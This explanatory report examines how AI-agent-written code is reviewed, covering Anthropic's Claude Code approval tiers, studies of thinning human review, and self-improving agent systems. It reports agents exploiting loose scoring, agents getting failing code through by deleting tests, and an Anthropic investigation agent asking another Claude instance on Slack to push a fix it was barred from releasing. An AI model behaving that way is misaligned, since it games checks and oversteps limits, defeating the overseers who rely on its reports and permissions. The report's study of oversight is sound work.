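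The developer can also fork the run by copying the first 399 events into a second run, leaving out the rule change and letting the agent continue. Comparing the two runs then shows which facts, links and edits differ. The shared events don't have to be rerun, so testing an edit this way takes little compute. But both runs need new model replies after the fork, and these vary by chance. One pair of runs is therefore as weak a test as one attempt at one task, and a developer would need many forks, from different points, to learn whether the rule helps.

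Nakajima's demonstration is a program that researches three invented companies for an investor. It produced 671 events, including 103 model calls, and a reader can trace each claim in the final memos back to the call that produced it. Nakajima suggests that self-improving agents would benefit from the same records, but did not build or test such an agent.

Like any other reversal, replay can't undo what the agent did in the outside world, such as sending an email. Each replay starts from the first event, so it takes longer as the log grows. Faults like the hidden clock reading show up only when someone replays the run.

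### What reaches a person

| Design | What a person decides | What a person won't see without looking for it |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity Machine | Whether to activate an edit that gains more than 0.3 | Smaller edits that pass, and edits that fail on cost |
| AskALCF | Which edits to make and keep, and whether to approve each ticket reply and documentation change | Most chat answers and their diagnoses: experts labelled 150 of 2,174 |
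| ActiveGraph | Which changes to inspect, compare or roll back | Any change that nobody looks up |

The rejected playbook in Ganesan's system shows the drawback of reserving human attention for large gains. He says that whether a gain of 0.017 is worth twice the cost is a policy question for a human, but under the rules the kernel settles it automatically. Meanwhile, edit A in the example above would go live even though it may have made the agent slightly worse.

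People also normally decide whether a scoring program is sound, but Ganesan's system has an autonomous mode that replaces this approval with machine checks. The kernel tries the program on known cases, a second agent attacks it with false solutions, and a third agent checks the final answer independently. In one of three autonomous runs, the agent was looking for a sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list) with fewer than the record 180 comparisons. The agent that set up the task entered the scoring range backwards, so a poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the record scored 0.455. A network with 179 comparisons would have broken the record, but the system would have scored it 0.364 and left it out of the final report.

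None of the checks caught the error, because they tested whether the program accepted valid networks but not whether it ranked better ones higher. The agent that wrote the report noticed that two scores didn't match but didn't find out why. The error did no harm, because the search never found a network with 179 comparisons.

A human reviewer might have made the same mistake. Ganesan made it himself when setting up a chip-design task, but noticed and cancelled the run before any agent had started. He also found that reading the agents' notes was an easy way to catch problems that don't show in the scores. Agents exploited loose scoring in four cases, and in two of them they had described the exploit in writing before he spotted it in the results.

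## How agent-written code is reviewed before and after release

Ganesan's system put one edit through its tests in six days. Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day into its monorepo, a single repository that many projects share, up from about 2,500 in May 2026. Claude Code has a separate repository, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. These are Anthropic's own figures, published on October 15 in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). The post follows a change from an agent's session to the users. Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that whether a person has read the code is a poor guide to safety, and that it is better to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it.

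A hypothetical example shows what each check can do. An engineer asks Claude to make Claude Code start faster, and Claude has the program save a processed copy of the user's settings to disk. The change has a bug. If the user edits the settings file, the program keeps using the old copy.

### Before the pull request

Most review on the Claude Code team now happens before a pull request exists. The engineer gives Claude a way to check its work, such as tests, a build or a screenshot to compare with the design, and asks to see the output. A second agent then reviews the diff without access to the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* ("Still worn out by pull requests?"), a Japanese summary of the post, reports that many engineers also run internal skills that look for bugs, simplify the diff or test the feature from start to finish. Boris Cherny, who created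 Claude Code, estimates that results are two to three times better when Claude can check its own work.

In the example, Claude's tests would probably pass. They would confirm that the program starts faster and loads the right settings, but miss the bug unless a test edited the file between two starts. An agent that overlooked this case while writing the code can easily overlook it again while writing the tests. The second agent has a better chance of catching the bug because it starts from the diff, not from the reasoning that produced it.

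When the AI reviewer keeps finding the same kind of mistake, the team tries to prevent it by changing a skill, an automatic style rule or one of two instruction files. CLAUDE.md describes the project, and REVIEW.md is where the owners of a piece of code tell the reviewer what matters there. A badly worded line in REVIEW.md could weaken many later reviews.

### Checks on every pull request

Once the pull request is open, a set of required tests, called continuous integration (CI), runs automatically. CI checks the code's style and data types, tests it on several operating systems, and builds and packages the program. A failure at any point blocks the merge.

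The best CI checks give the same result every time. During a two-week effort in August to speed up the claude.ai website, Claude found that elapsed time varied too much between runs to serve as a test, so it counted processor instructions instead. A CI check then rejected any change that raised the count again, as described in Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). This kind of check doesn't need a noise band like the one in Ganesan's rules.

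Claude also reviews every pull request before a person looks at it. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, comparing the diff with the rest of the repository and with the stated purpose of the change. Other agents then vote on each finding, and the system posts only findings with enough support, in order of severity. It leaves out remarks about style alone. Each comment has one of three labels: "Important", "Nit" (a minor issue) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that predates the change). Every finding blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the discussion with a reason.

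Voting reduces false alarms, but it can also discard subtle bugs. Suppose that three agents vote and two must agree. If each has a 90% chance of recognizing an obvious bug, the finding survives 97% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance of recognizing a subtle one, it survives 22% of the time, even though one of the searching agents had found it. (The figures are invented and assume that the agents err independently.)

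A separate security review follows the same blocking rule. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes its wider practice. Each reviewing agent has a narrow task and access to records of past incidents, and must write a proof that its finding is valid. Conventional scanning programs run alongside the agents. Further tests check rules that must always hold, such as that no user can read another's data, and trigger additional manual reviews.

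When agents review agent-written code, the review can also go on for a very long time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team found that about 59% of the lines the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. An agent also acts on every trivial comment, which a person might ignore, and each fix starts another round.

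The team changed its rules for repeat reviews. @IT reports that the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, while the share that needed five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. A reviewer that raised no issues would finish every review in one round, so the team also tracks recall, the share of known bugs that the reviewer finds.

### Zero, one or two approvals

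After the automated reviews, a program called a classifier reads the change and assigns it a risk level. If this classifier finds that the change doesn't need another human reviewer, a second classifier can still flag it as needing one.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
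| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The highest-risk code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

Changes to some paths always need human approval, whatever the checks find. The sensitive areas in the middle row need one approval, and the cases in the bottom row need two. These paths include system prompts, so a person must approve any edit to Claude Code's main instructions. This safeguard is modest, because Anthropic's word limit in April looked harmless and got through weeks of testing.

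An inequality captures the reasoning behind tiers like these. Review by a person is worth its cost when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that a fault remains after the automated checks, $d$ is the probability that the person notices it, $L$ is the damage if it reaches users, and $c$ is the cost of the person's time. Suppose that $p$ is 2%, $d$ is 30% and a review costs $40. For a caching bug that would do $10,000 of damage, the expected saving is $60 and the review is worthwhile. For a small internal feature with $200 at stake, the saving is $1.20. Anything that makes mistakes easier to undo reduces $L$, so a team with good rollback can reasonably ask for fewer approvals. Rollback does much less for damage that is permanent, such as a leak of customers' data.

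The classifier's weakness is that it has to judge risk from the change itself. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken the service's login system. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer later admitted they wouldn't have caught it. A classifier that rated the change as routine would not have requested a human reviewer.

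Osmani, Lunt and Wang say the team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. For agent-written code, the author is usually the engineer who gave Claude the task. If human review means inspection by someone other than the author, a change that reaches users with only its author in the loop has had no human review. The engineer has some distance from the code because they didn't write it line by line, but they did write the request. If they forgot that users edit their settings, they are unlikely to look for the bug in the example.

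The range of changes Claude may approve grew quickly in 2026. When Anthropic announced its AI reviewer in March, it left every approval to people. In July, Willison noted after a session about Claude Code that people still reviewed critical changes by hand, but the team relied increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers". By October, low-risk changes could merge without a person's approval. In November, the company released a test version of a similar system for customers. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how one agent reviews changes, a second fixes failed tests and responds to comments, and a third approves whatever the team's policy allows.

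The customer writes that policy in a file in the repository. An agent that proposes changes to the repository could also propose a change to this file, so it should be one of the first things a team requires a person to review. Anthropic advises most customers to start in a mode where the approving agent only records what it would have done.

### Merging, release and rollback

Two changes can pass every test separately and still fail together, for example if one renames a function and the other adds a call to the old name. The Claude Code repository therefore has a merge queue, which applies each change to the latest version of the code and runs the checks again before merging it.

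This doesn't work for the monorepo, where thousands of changes merge in parallel and cannot all wait for one another. According to another Japanese report, @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* ("Within a year, other companies will find Git at its limit too"), Anthropic relies there on tests after the merge but before deployment, and Claude repairs the conflicts. The shared code can be broken for a while, but the tests should stop the fault before it reaches users. The engineers who built the monorepo's new version-control system review what each change is meant to do and no longer read the code line by line.

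New behaviour in Claude Code usually starts behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn it on for some users and off again without a new release. Anthropic's employees get it first, and the public then gets it through a "latest" channel and, later, a "stable" one. The change's author and an engineer on weekly duty watch for trouble and can turn off the flag, repair the code or revert the change. After an incident, the team asks which layer should have caught the problem.

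In the example, suppose the engineer who approves the caching change misses the bug. The next morning, an employee edits the settings file, sees that the edit has no effect and complains, and the engineer on duty turns off the flag. The system has worked as intended, since no customer saw the bug. But this depends on an employee happening to trigger the bug, and one that affects only an unusual operating system or a very large company could pass through the internal stage unnoticed.

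The team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically require more approvals when reverts or incidents increase. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human review. Until then, someone has to read the dashboard and decide whether to tighten the rules.

### What the revert rate leaves out

Osmani, Lunt and Wang's main result is that from June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If agents had added a lot of obviously broken code to the product, this share would probably have risen. The result is therefore some evidence that quality did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that the code improved.

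The number of reverts can rise even when the share of merged pull requests that a team reverts falls sharply. Suppose a team merges 1,000 pull requests in June and reverts 5% of them, or 50. If it merges 2,000 in September and reverts 3%, the share has fallen by 40%, but the number of reverts has risen to 60.

A revert also requires someone to notice a fault and to choose this way of dealing with it. Let $q$ be the share of merged changes with a fault, $n$ the share of those faults that anyone has noticed, and $v$ the share of noticed faults that lead to a revert. If each faulty change leads to at most one revert,

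$$\text{reverted share} = q \cdot n \cdot v.$$

With invented figures, the reverted share in June is 5% × 80% × 75% = 3%. If $q$ stays at 5% in September but $n$ and $v$ both fall to 60%, the share drops by 40%, to 1.8%, even though there are as many faults per change as before.

The values of $n$ and $v$ might fall for ordinary reasons. By any given date, people have had less time to find faults in September's changes than in June's. In the caching example, the engineer on duty turned off a flag instead of reverting the change, so the count of reverts would omit that bug. It would also omit a bug that the team repaired with a further change. Smaller pull requests can also lower the reverted share. If a team splits every change in two and each faulty change has its fault in only one half, the share drops by half while the product stays the same.

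The team also tracks incidents, so serious faults are less likely to be left out of its figures. But incidents, too, are counted only if someone notices them. A slow leak of private data or a badly designed component that will cause trouble next year affects neither number.

Deliberately looking for faults gives better evidence. Clinton reports that a person checks a sample of automated approvals across the company, weighted toward risky changes, and that the security team tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers. Planted faults are especially informative because the team knows they are there and can count how many the reviewer misses. Random samples need to be large to catch rare errors. If one approval in 500 is wrong, a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including a wrong one, and a 95% chance takes a sample of about 1,500.

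### How well AI reviewers perform

Before Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, compared with 54% by March 2026. Clinton repeats these figures and attributes the increase to the requirement that agents prove their findings. The increase shows that many more changes get a detailed response, but the measure gives a comment on a real but trivial flaw the same weight as one that prevents a disaster.

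According to the same announcement, the reviewer found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that the comments are usually right. But engineers may not have marked every false alarm, so the true error rate could be higher. A review took about 20 minutes and cost customers $15 to $25 on average, so a team with 200 pull requests a week would pay $3,000 to $5,000 a week.

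Nearly all of a reviewer's comments can be correct while it misses most of the bugs. Precision is the share of its findings that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that it finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real bugs reported}}{\text{all reports}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real bugs reported}}{\text{all real bugs}}.$$

The 1% figure concerns precision. The best available clue about recall is in Clinton's article. Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and concluded that its current automated processes, which include conventional checks as well as AI review, would have caught about a third of them.

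Catching a third of these bugs is useful because they had all got past the company's earlier defences. That also means they were probably harder to find than ordinary bugs, so the reviewer may catch a larger share of ordinary bugs. But the estimate could also be too high, because the reviewing agents can consult records of past incidents. The test would have been much easier if it included those incidents, and Clinton doesn't explain how the company guarded against this. Even if the estimate is right, about two thirds of the bugs that hurt users would still have got through.

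The Claude Code team tests its reviewer every day on a collection of pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted. Engineers who know the code have marked where each bug is. This is a good way to check whether a new prompt or model makes the reviewer worse, but the collection contains only bugs that people eventually noticed. A reviewer could get better at finding these and still miss the kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

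Outside Anthropic, AI review seems to save time more reliably than it improves quality. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) examines 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects as the projects moved from human reviewers to language models and then to agents. Reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were associated with faster decisions, both in projects that adopted AI gradually and in those that adopted agents rapidly, but review quality did not improve along with speed. The study is observational, so the projects that got faster may have differed in other ways.

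*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines what happened to open-source maintainers after GitHub released an AI reviewer for Copilot, its coding assistant, in February 2025. The study followed 689 maintainers who started using the reviewer and 1,902 who didn't, across 3,937 projects written mainly in Python. To estimate the effect, it compared the change in each adopter's work with the change over the same months among maintainers who hadn't adopted the reviewer yet.

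The maintainers had more work, with about 10% more pull requests and 14% more review comments on each one. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month and then fell below those of the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. People submitted smaller changes, with 14.1% fewer added lines. Xu and colleagues suggest that quick and predictable feedback encourages people to submit more.

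The study measured speed by estimating the rate at which open pull requests merge at any moment. Compared with all pull requests that had no Copilot review, those with one merged at a 4.2% higher rate if they came from human accounts and a 21.5% lower rate if they came from automated accounts. Because the comparison group included both kinds of account, part of the lower rate may reflect how slowly maintainers deal with automated submissions in general. The advantage of AI review also shrank as changes got larger, which fits the idea that large changes still need a person's attention.

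The study provides limited evidence about coding agents because only 13 of the 119 automated accounts were agents. Most of the accounts followed fixed rules, for example to update a project's dependencies. Xu and colleagues counted code that a person submitted with an agent's help as human. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the reviewer, and someone who expects many submissions has more reason to turn it on. Above all, the study measured workload and speed, and a quick merge doesn't prove that the code was good.

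### When the author and the reviewer share a model

An AI reviewer is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. A fresh context protects a reviewer from confusion in that agent's conversation, and a narrow task makes it look in places that others would skip, but neither changes what the model learned in training. Clinton argues that several specialized reviewers are better than one general reviewer partly because they "do not share biases and blindspots", but this claim is too strong for agents that run on the same model.

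Suppose the model has learned from old documentation that a library function checks the user's permissions, but the current version no longer does. The agent writing the code leaves out the check because it seems unnecessary, and a reviewer making the same mistake approves the shorter code. If one of the agents searching for problems reports the missing check, the others may outvote it.

A simple model shows why more reviewers can't solve this. Let $c$ be the share of faults that no copy of the model can recognize, and $m$ the probability that one reviewer misses any other fault. If $k$ reviewers otherwise err independently, the probability that they all miss a fault is

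$$P(\text{all miss}) = c + (1-c)\,m^k.$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $m = 0.5$, a single reviewer misses 60% of faults and five reviewers together miss 22.5%. Adding more reviewers never brings the figure below 20%. If their errors were fully independent, five reviewers who each miss 60% would together miss only 8%. These values of $c$ and $m$ are invented, but a team could roughly estimate $c$ by counting the known bugs that its reviewer misses on every run.

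Some evidence of shared judgement comes from outside programming. Xu and colleagues cite work by Baumann and colleagues on academic peer review, in which AI reviewers gave more uniform assessments than human reviewers, and superficial rewriting with AI could manipulate the AI reviewers' scores. These findings are only suggestive for code, because a program can run code and check the result.

The best way to catch errors that the author and reviewer share is to add checks that are less likely to share them. A test's result doesn't depend on what the reviewer believes, although the test helps less if the agent that misunderstood the task also wrote it. A reviewer built on another company's model should share fewer errors with the author. A person who knows the system's history can contribute facts that no model was trained on.

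Separating the agents' jobs also requires more than separate instructions. Anthropic has an agent that investigates failures and may write reports but cannot release repairs. After a model upgrade, this agent contacted another Claude instance on Slack, the company's chat system, and asked it to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. Clinton concludes that a boundary should depend on what an agent can access, including other agents, and not on its instructions.

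### Other rules for the same problem

The best review process for a team depends on how much harm a faulty change could do. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a solo developer with no users and a team with a ten-year-old application have different problems to solve. Organizations differ most over whether an AI review can ever replace a person's approval.

| Rules | Role of AI review | When a change can merge without a person's approval |
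|---|---|---|
| GitHub's guidance | Comments before a person reads the change | Never |
| Open-source projects with Copilot's reviewer | Comments for the maintainer | Never |
| Claude Code team | Blocks the merge until someone deals with its findings | When the classifiers ask for nobody and all checks pass |
| Meta's RADAR | One stage in an automatic decision | When the predicted risk is low enough and the other checks pass |

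GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* tells developers to treat automated review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement". It proposes a review of about ten minutes that begins with the tests, because an agent can get failing code through by deleting a test or skipping a step. Reviewers should refuse any change that weakens the tests unless it is explicitly justified. They should then search the repository for existing code that does the same job as any new function, since agents often write duplicates.

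The reviewer then spends most of the remaining time tracing the most important path through the change, from input to output. In the caching example, the reviewer would start from the settings file and check at each step which copy the program is using. This would make the bug hard to miss, whereas someone who only skimmed the diff would see tidy code and passing tests. GitHub also recommends requiring a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and sending back any change that touches more than five unrelated files. This advice assumes a person has ten minutes for each pull request, which becomes less realistic as the number of pull requests grows.

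The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lets AI reviewers approve code as well as block it. It first tried giving a language model a diff and a simple prompt, but got vague suggestions and invented errors. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that uses up to seven specialized agents, for areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicates, judges how serious each finding is and posts a single comment. Cloudflare reports "impressive accuracy" over tens of thousands of changes, though this is its own assessment.

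Meta relies more on prediction. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system in which a statistical model estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. Changes with low enough scores can go through automatically after further checks. When Meta relaxed the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, the share of changes handled automatically reached 60.31%, reportedly without breaching its safety limits. Because a percentile ranks changes against each other, the same proportion would still fall below the threshold if every change became twice as risky and Meta recalculated the ranking. Under a fixed limit on predicted incidents, fewer changes would qualify.

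Anthropic gives its customers more cautious advice than its own Claude Code team follows. In its training material, *ai in the pr review loop*, every pull request goes through the same AI checks, but a required setting also blocks the merge until a code owner approves. People then focus on whether the change does what was planned and whether the risk is acceptable.

Open-source projects have a particular reason to keep strict rules, because strangers can send them unlimited work with almost no effort. A company can hire more reviewers or limit how many agents its engineers run, but a volunteer maintainer controls only what the project accepts. Some projects close a submission channel altogether. In January 2026, cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Xu and colleagues report that low-quality, AI-generated submissions had taken up a great deal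 of the maintainers' time and produced few usable findings. Ending the payments gives people less reason to send bad reports, but it also takes away a reward for finding real flaws.

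## How human review thins out as the number of changes grows

cURL could discourage unwanted reports by ending its payments. A company that gives agents to its own engineers is in a different position, because it wants the extra changes. Its reviewers still read at about the same speed as before, so unless it finds more of them, they have to read less closely or leave some changes unread. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes an extreme case.

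### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the original in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and his team kept fixing crashes and memory leaks. He wanted to move to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. He estimated that the rewrite would have taken a small team a full year. In May 2026, Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig (not counting comments) and repaired the result in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

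At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading that many lines would take

$$\frac{535{,}496}{400} \approx 1{,}340 \text{ hours},$$

or more than 33 weeks of full-time work. Sixteen people could have done it in 11 eight-hour days if they did nothing else. The pull request actually added over a million lines, which would nearly double these figures. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough to keep 195 readers busy.

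Sumner put much of his effort into the procedure. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which he read. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the procedure instead of fixing the code by hand.

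Two more instances of Claude reviewed each piece of code before it was final. They saw only the diff and were instructed to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to a library that would release it later, but also released it immediately, which could have crashed the program. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first translation took about two days and that Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

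The most independent check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million individual checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they work on both the Zig and Rust versions. Such tests suit a translation unusually well because the old program defines the right answer for everything they cover. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, and reviewers that use the same model as the author may make the same mistakes.

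In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, so the new version of Bun was already running on users' computers.

### A company that doubled its output

Most teams will never merge a million lines at once, but their reviewers can still fall behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the tools and set no spending limits.

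Early adopters of AI already opened many more pull requests than their colleagues, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have been misleading. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI. They used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their basic model is

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 P_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

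where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ opened in month $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is that developer's usual level. $A_{it}$ is 1 in months when the developer used AI, $P_t$ is 1 after the June announcement, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. They fitted it to the 564 developers with at least three active months, including 113 who never used the tools according to the usage logs.

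The estimate for $\beta_1$ is 0.354, or about 42% more pull requests. The increase falls to 22% when the model controls for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain grew as developers used the tools more, and He and colleagues' main estimate, based on April 2026 usage, is 46%.

In unadjusted figures, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI use very probably caused part of this increase, though it is hard to tell how much. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, regardless of its cause.

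### Twice the load on each reviewer

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

Suppose that $R$ reviewers each spend $h$ hours a month on reviews, and $V$ changes arrive. If they review a share $s$ of the changes and spend an average of $t$ hours on each of those,

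$$s \cdot t = \frac{R\,h}{V}.$$

With 1.5 times the reviewers and 3.1 times the changes, the review time available per change falls to 48% of its former value unless each reviewer spends more hours reviewing. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell less, from 89% to 68%, or about three quarters of its former value. If hours per reviewer stayed the same, the time spent on each reviewed change must have fallen by more than a third. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

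He and colleagues counted comments but didn't measure reading time. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84% and overtook human review soon after the announcement.

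These percentages don't show that people did more reviewing in total. The table applies them to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. The calculation is rough and assumes that the earlier percentages hold for those months.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
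| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. But approvals without comment nearly tripled, and changes with no human review increased ninefold. A reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, so the middle row may contain both good and bad reviews. The bottom row is less ambiguous because no human reviewed those changes.

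These review figures record how one company changed over time, so the estimate of AI's effect on output doesn't apply to them. Part of the decline may be due to new rules, since late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Waiting times also grew as reviewers fell behind. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure later fell overall, but for pull requests with a written human comment it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up mainly by sending fewer changes through this slower kind of review.

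### Flat revert rates and more bug fixes

As human review decreased, the share of pull requests that were reverted fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. Like the Claude Code team's figures, this is better evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against unnoticed faults.

He and colleagues also looked for early repairs. After merging an AI-authored pull request, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. People who merged AI-authored work seem to have been busier in general, without spending an unusual share of their time on repairs. The test is coarse because the researchers didn't check whether the fix touched the same code.

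Less reassuringly, the model implies that at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes might have cleared up old faults or repaired ones that agents had just introduced. Data from the company's issue tracker could have helped to distinguish these, but the researchers didn't have it.

### What developers say about the extra load

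He's figures can't show what reviewers were thinking when they approved a change without comment. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked for explanations in public writing by developers. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used language models to filter them, and sampled 3,100 for the models to label by topic. They then built a causal diagram, mostly by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

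In this account, a heavier load makes reviewers skim, and the resulting fatigue makes them skim more. Agent-written code often looks clean and conventional, which makes reviewers less wary. It also tends to come without an explanation of its design, so a conscientious reviewer has to work out what the code is meant to do before judging whether it does it. Some developers become more suspicious and read every line, which catches more faults but takes longer.

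Other developers think reading fewer changes is sensible. One wrote, "The goal isn't to put human eyes on all the code." If a team lets documentation fixes through automatically and uses the time to study changes to its login system, its coverage falls, but its review may improve. Requiring human approval for everything could make review worse by lengthening the queue until people approve changes just to clear it. The fall from 89% to 68% at He's company doesn't show whether review got better or worse, because it gives every pull request the same weight.

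Agarwal and colleagues offer their diagram as hypotheses to test. Its sources overrepresent enthusiastic early users and companies with tools to sell, and language models may have written some of those sources. The diagram is useful mainly because it explains how two developers can honestly report opposite effects of AI on review.

### Agent pull requests on GitHub

The largest figures for unreviewed work come from open source. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark by another user). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review by either a person or a program. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 58.8% had only AI reviewers, 10.1% had only human reviewers, and 31.1% had both. So only about 16% of all the pull requests had a recorded review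 by a person.

In the same repositories, 28.9% of agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 34.5% of people's. The share with at least one human reviewer was nearly the same, at 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for people. The high overall figure therefore probably has more to do with which projects use agents than with neglect of agents' work.

Duma and colleagues found that, in the shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with less than 2% on human pull requests. Most of the rest fell into a broad category that includes both detailed criticism and a simple "thanks". The number of human comments is therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone read the code.

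GitHub's records can also understate human attention. A developer may read their agent's whole diff in an editor and correct it before opening the pull request, leaving no record of a review. That inspection may be valuable, but it may not count as human review if the reviewer must be someone other than the author.

Whether the person who started an agent counts as a reviewer can reverse a comparison between agent and human changes. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 agent changes, 40 are examined only by the person who started the agent and 45 by somebody else, while 65 of 100 human changes are examined by somebody other than the author. Agent changes then have a higher review rate than human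 changes (85% against 65%) if the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and a lower one (45% against 65%) if that person doesn't.

The same researchers also found that review of agents' work increased over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the share for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. Projects may have been careless with agents at first and then applied their normal rules. Some of the improvement could also come from developers recording that they had looked at their own agents' work.

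The rise in coverage seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more agent code and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer becomes less demanding. Duma and colleagues' results may also be partly out of date, since they use a dataset that first appeared in 2025.

### Fewer comments per line in AI research projects

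*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured human review of pull requests in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 through June 2026. A pull request counted as reviewed only if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

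Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group, which they call "fleet operators", because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. They chose the accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether the accounts used AI, so some may run ordinary scripts rather than fleets of agents.

| Merged pull requests | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
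|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other accounts, no AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Other accounts, AI detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| Accounts with very high volume | 44–55% | 20% | 1.35–2.23 | 0.80 |

People still reviewed about four fifths of changes in the first group, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line on those they reviewed. This group certainly contains some undetected AI code, because many tools leave no traces. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only about 17% of all pull requests by mid-2026.

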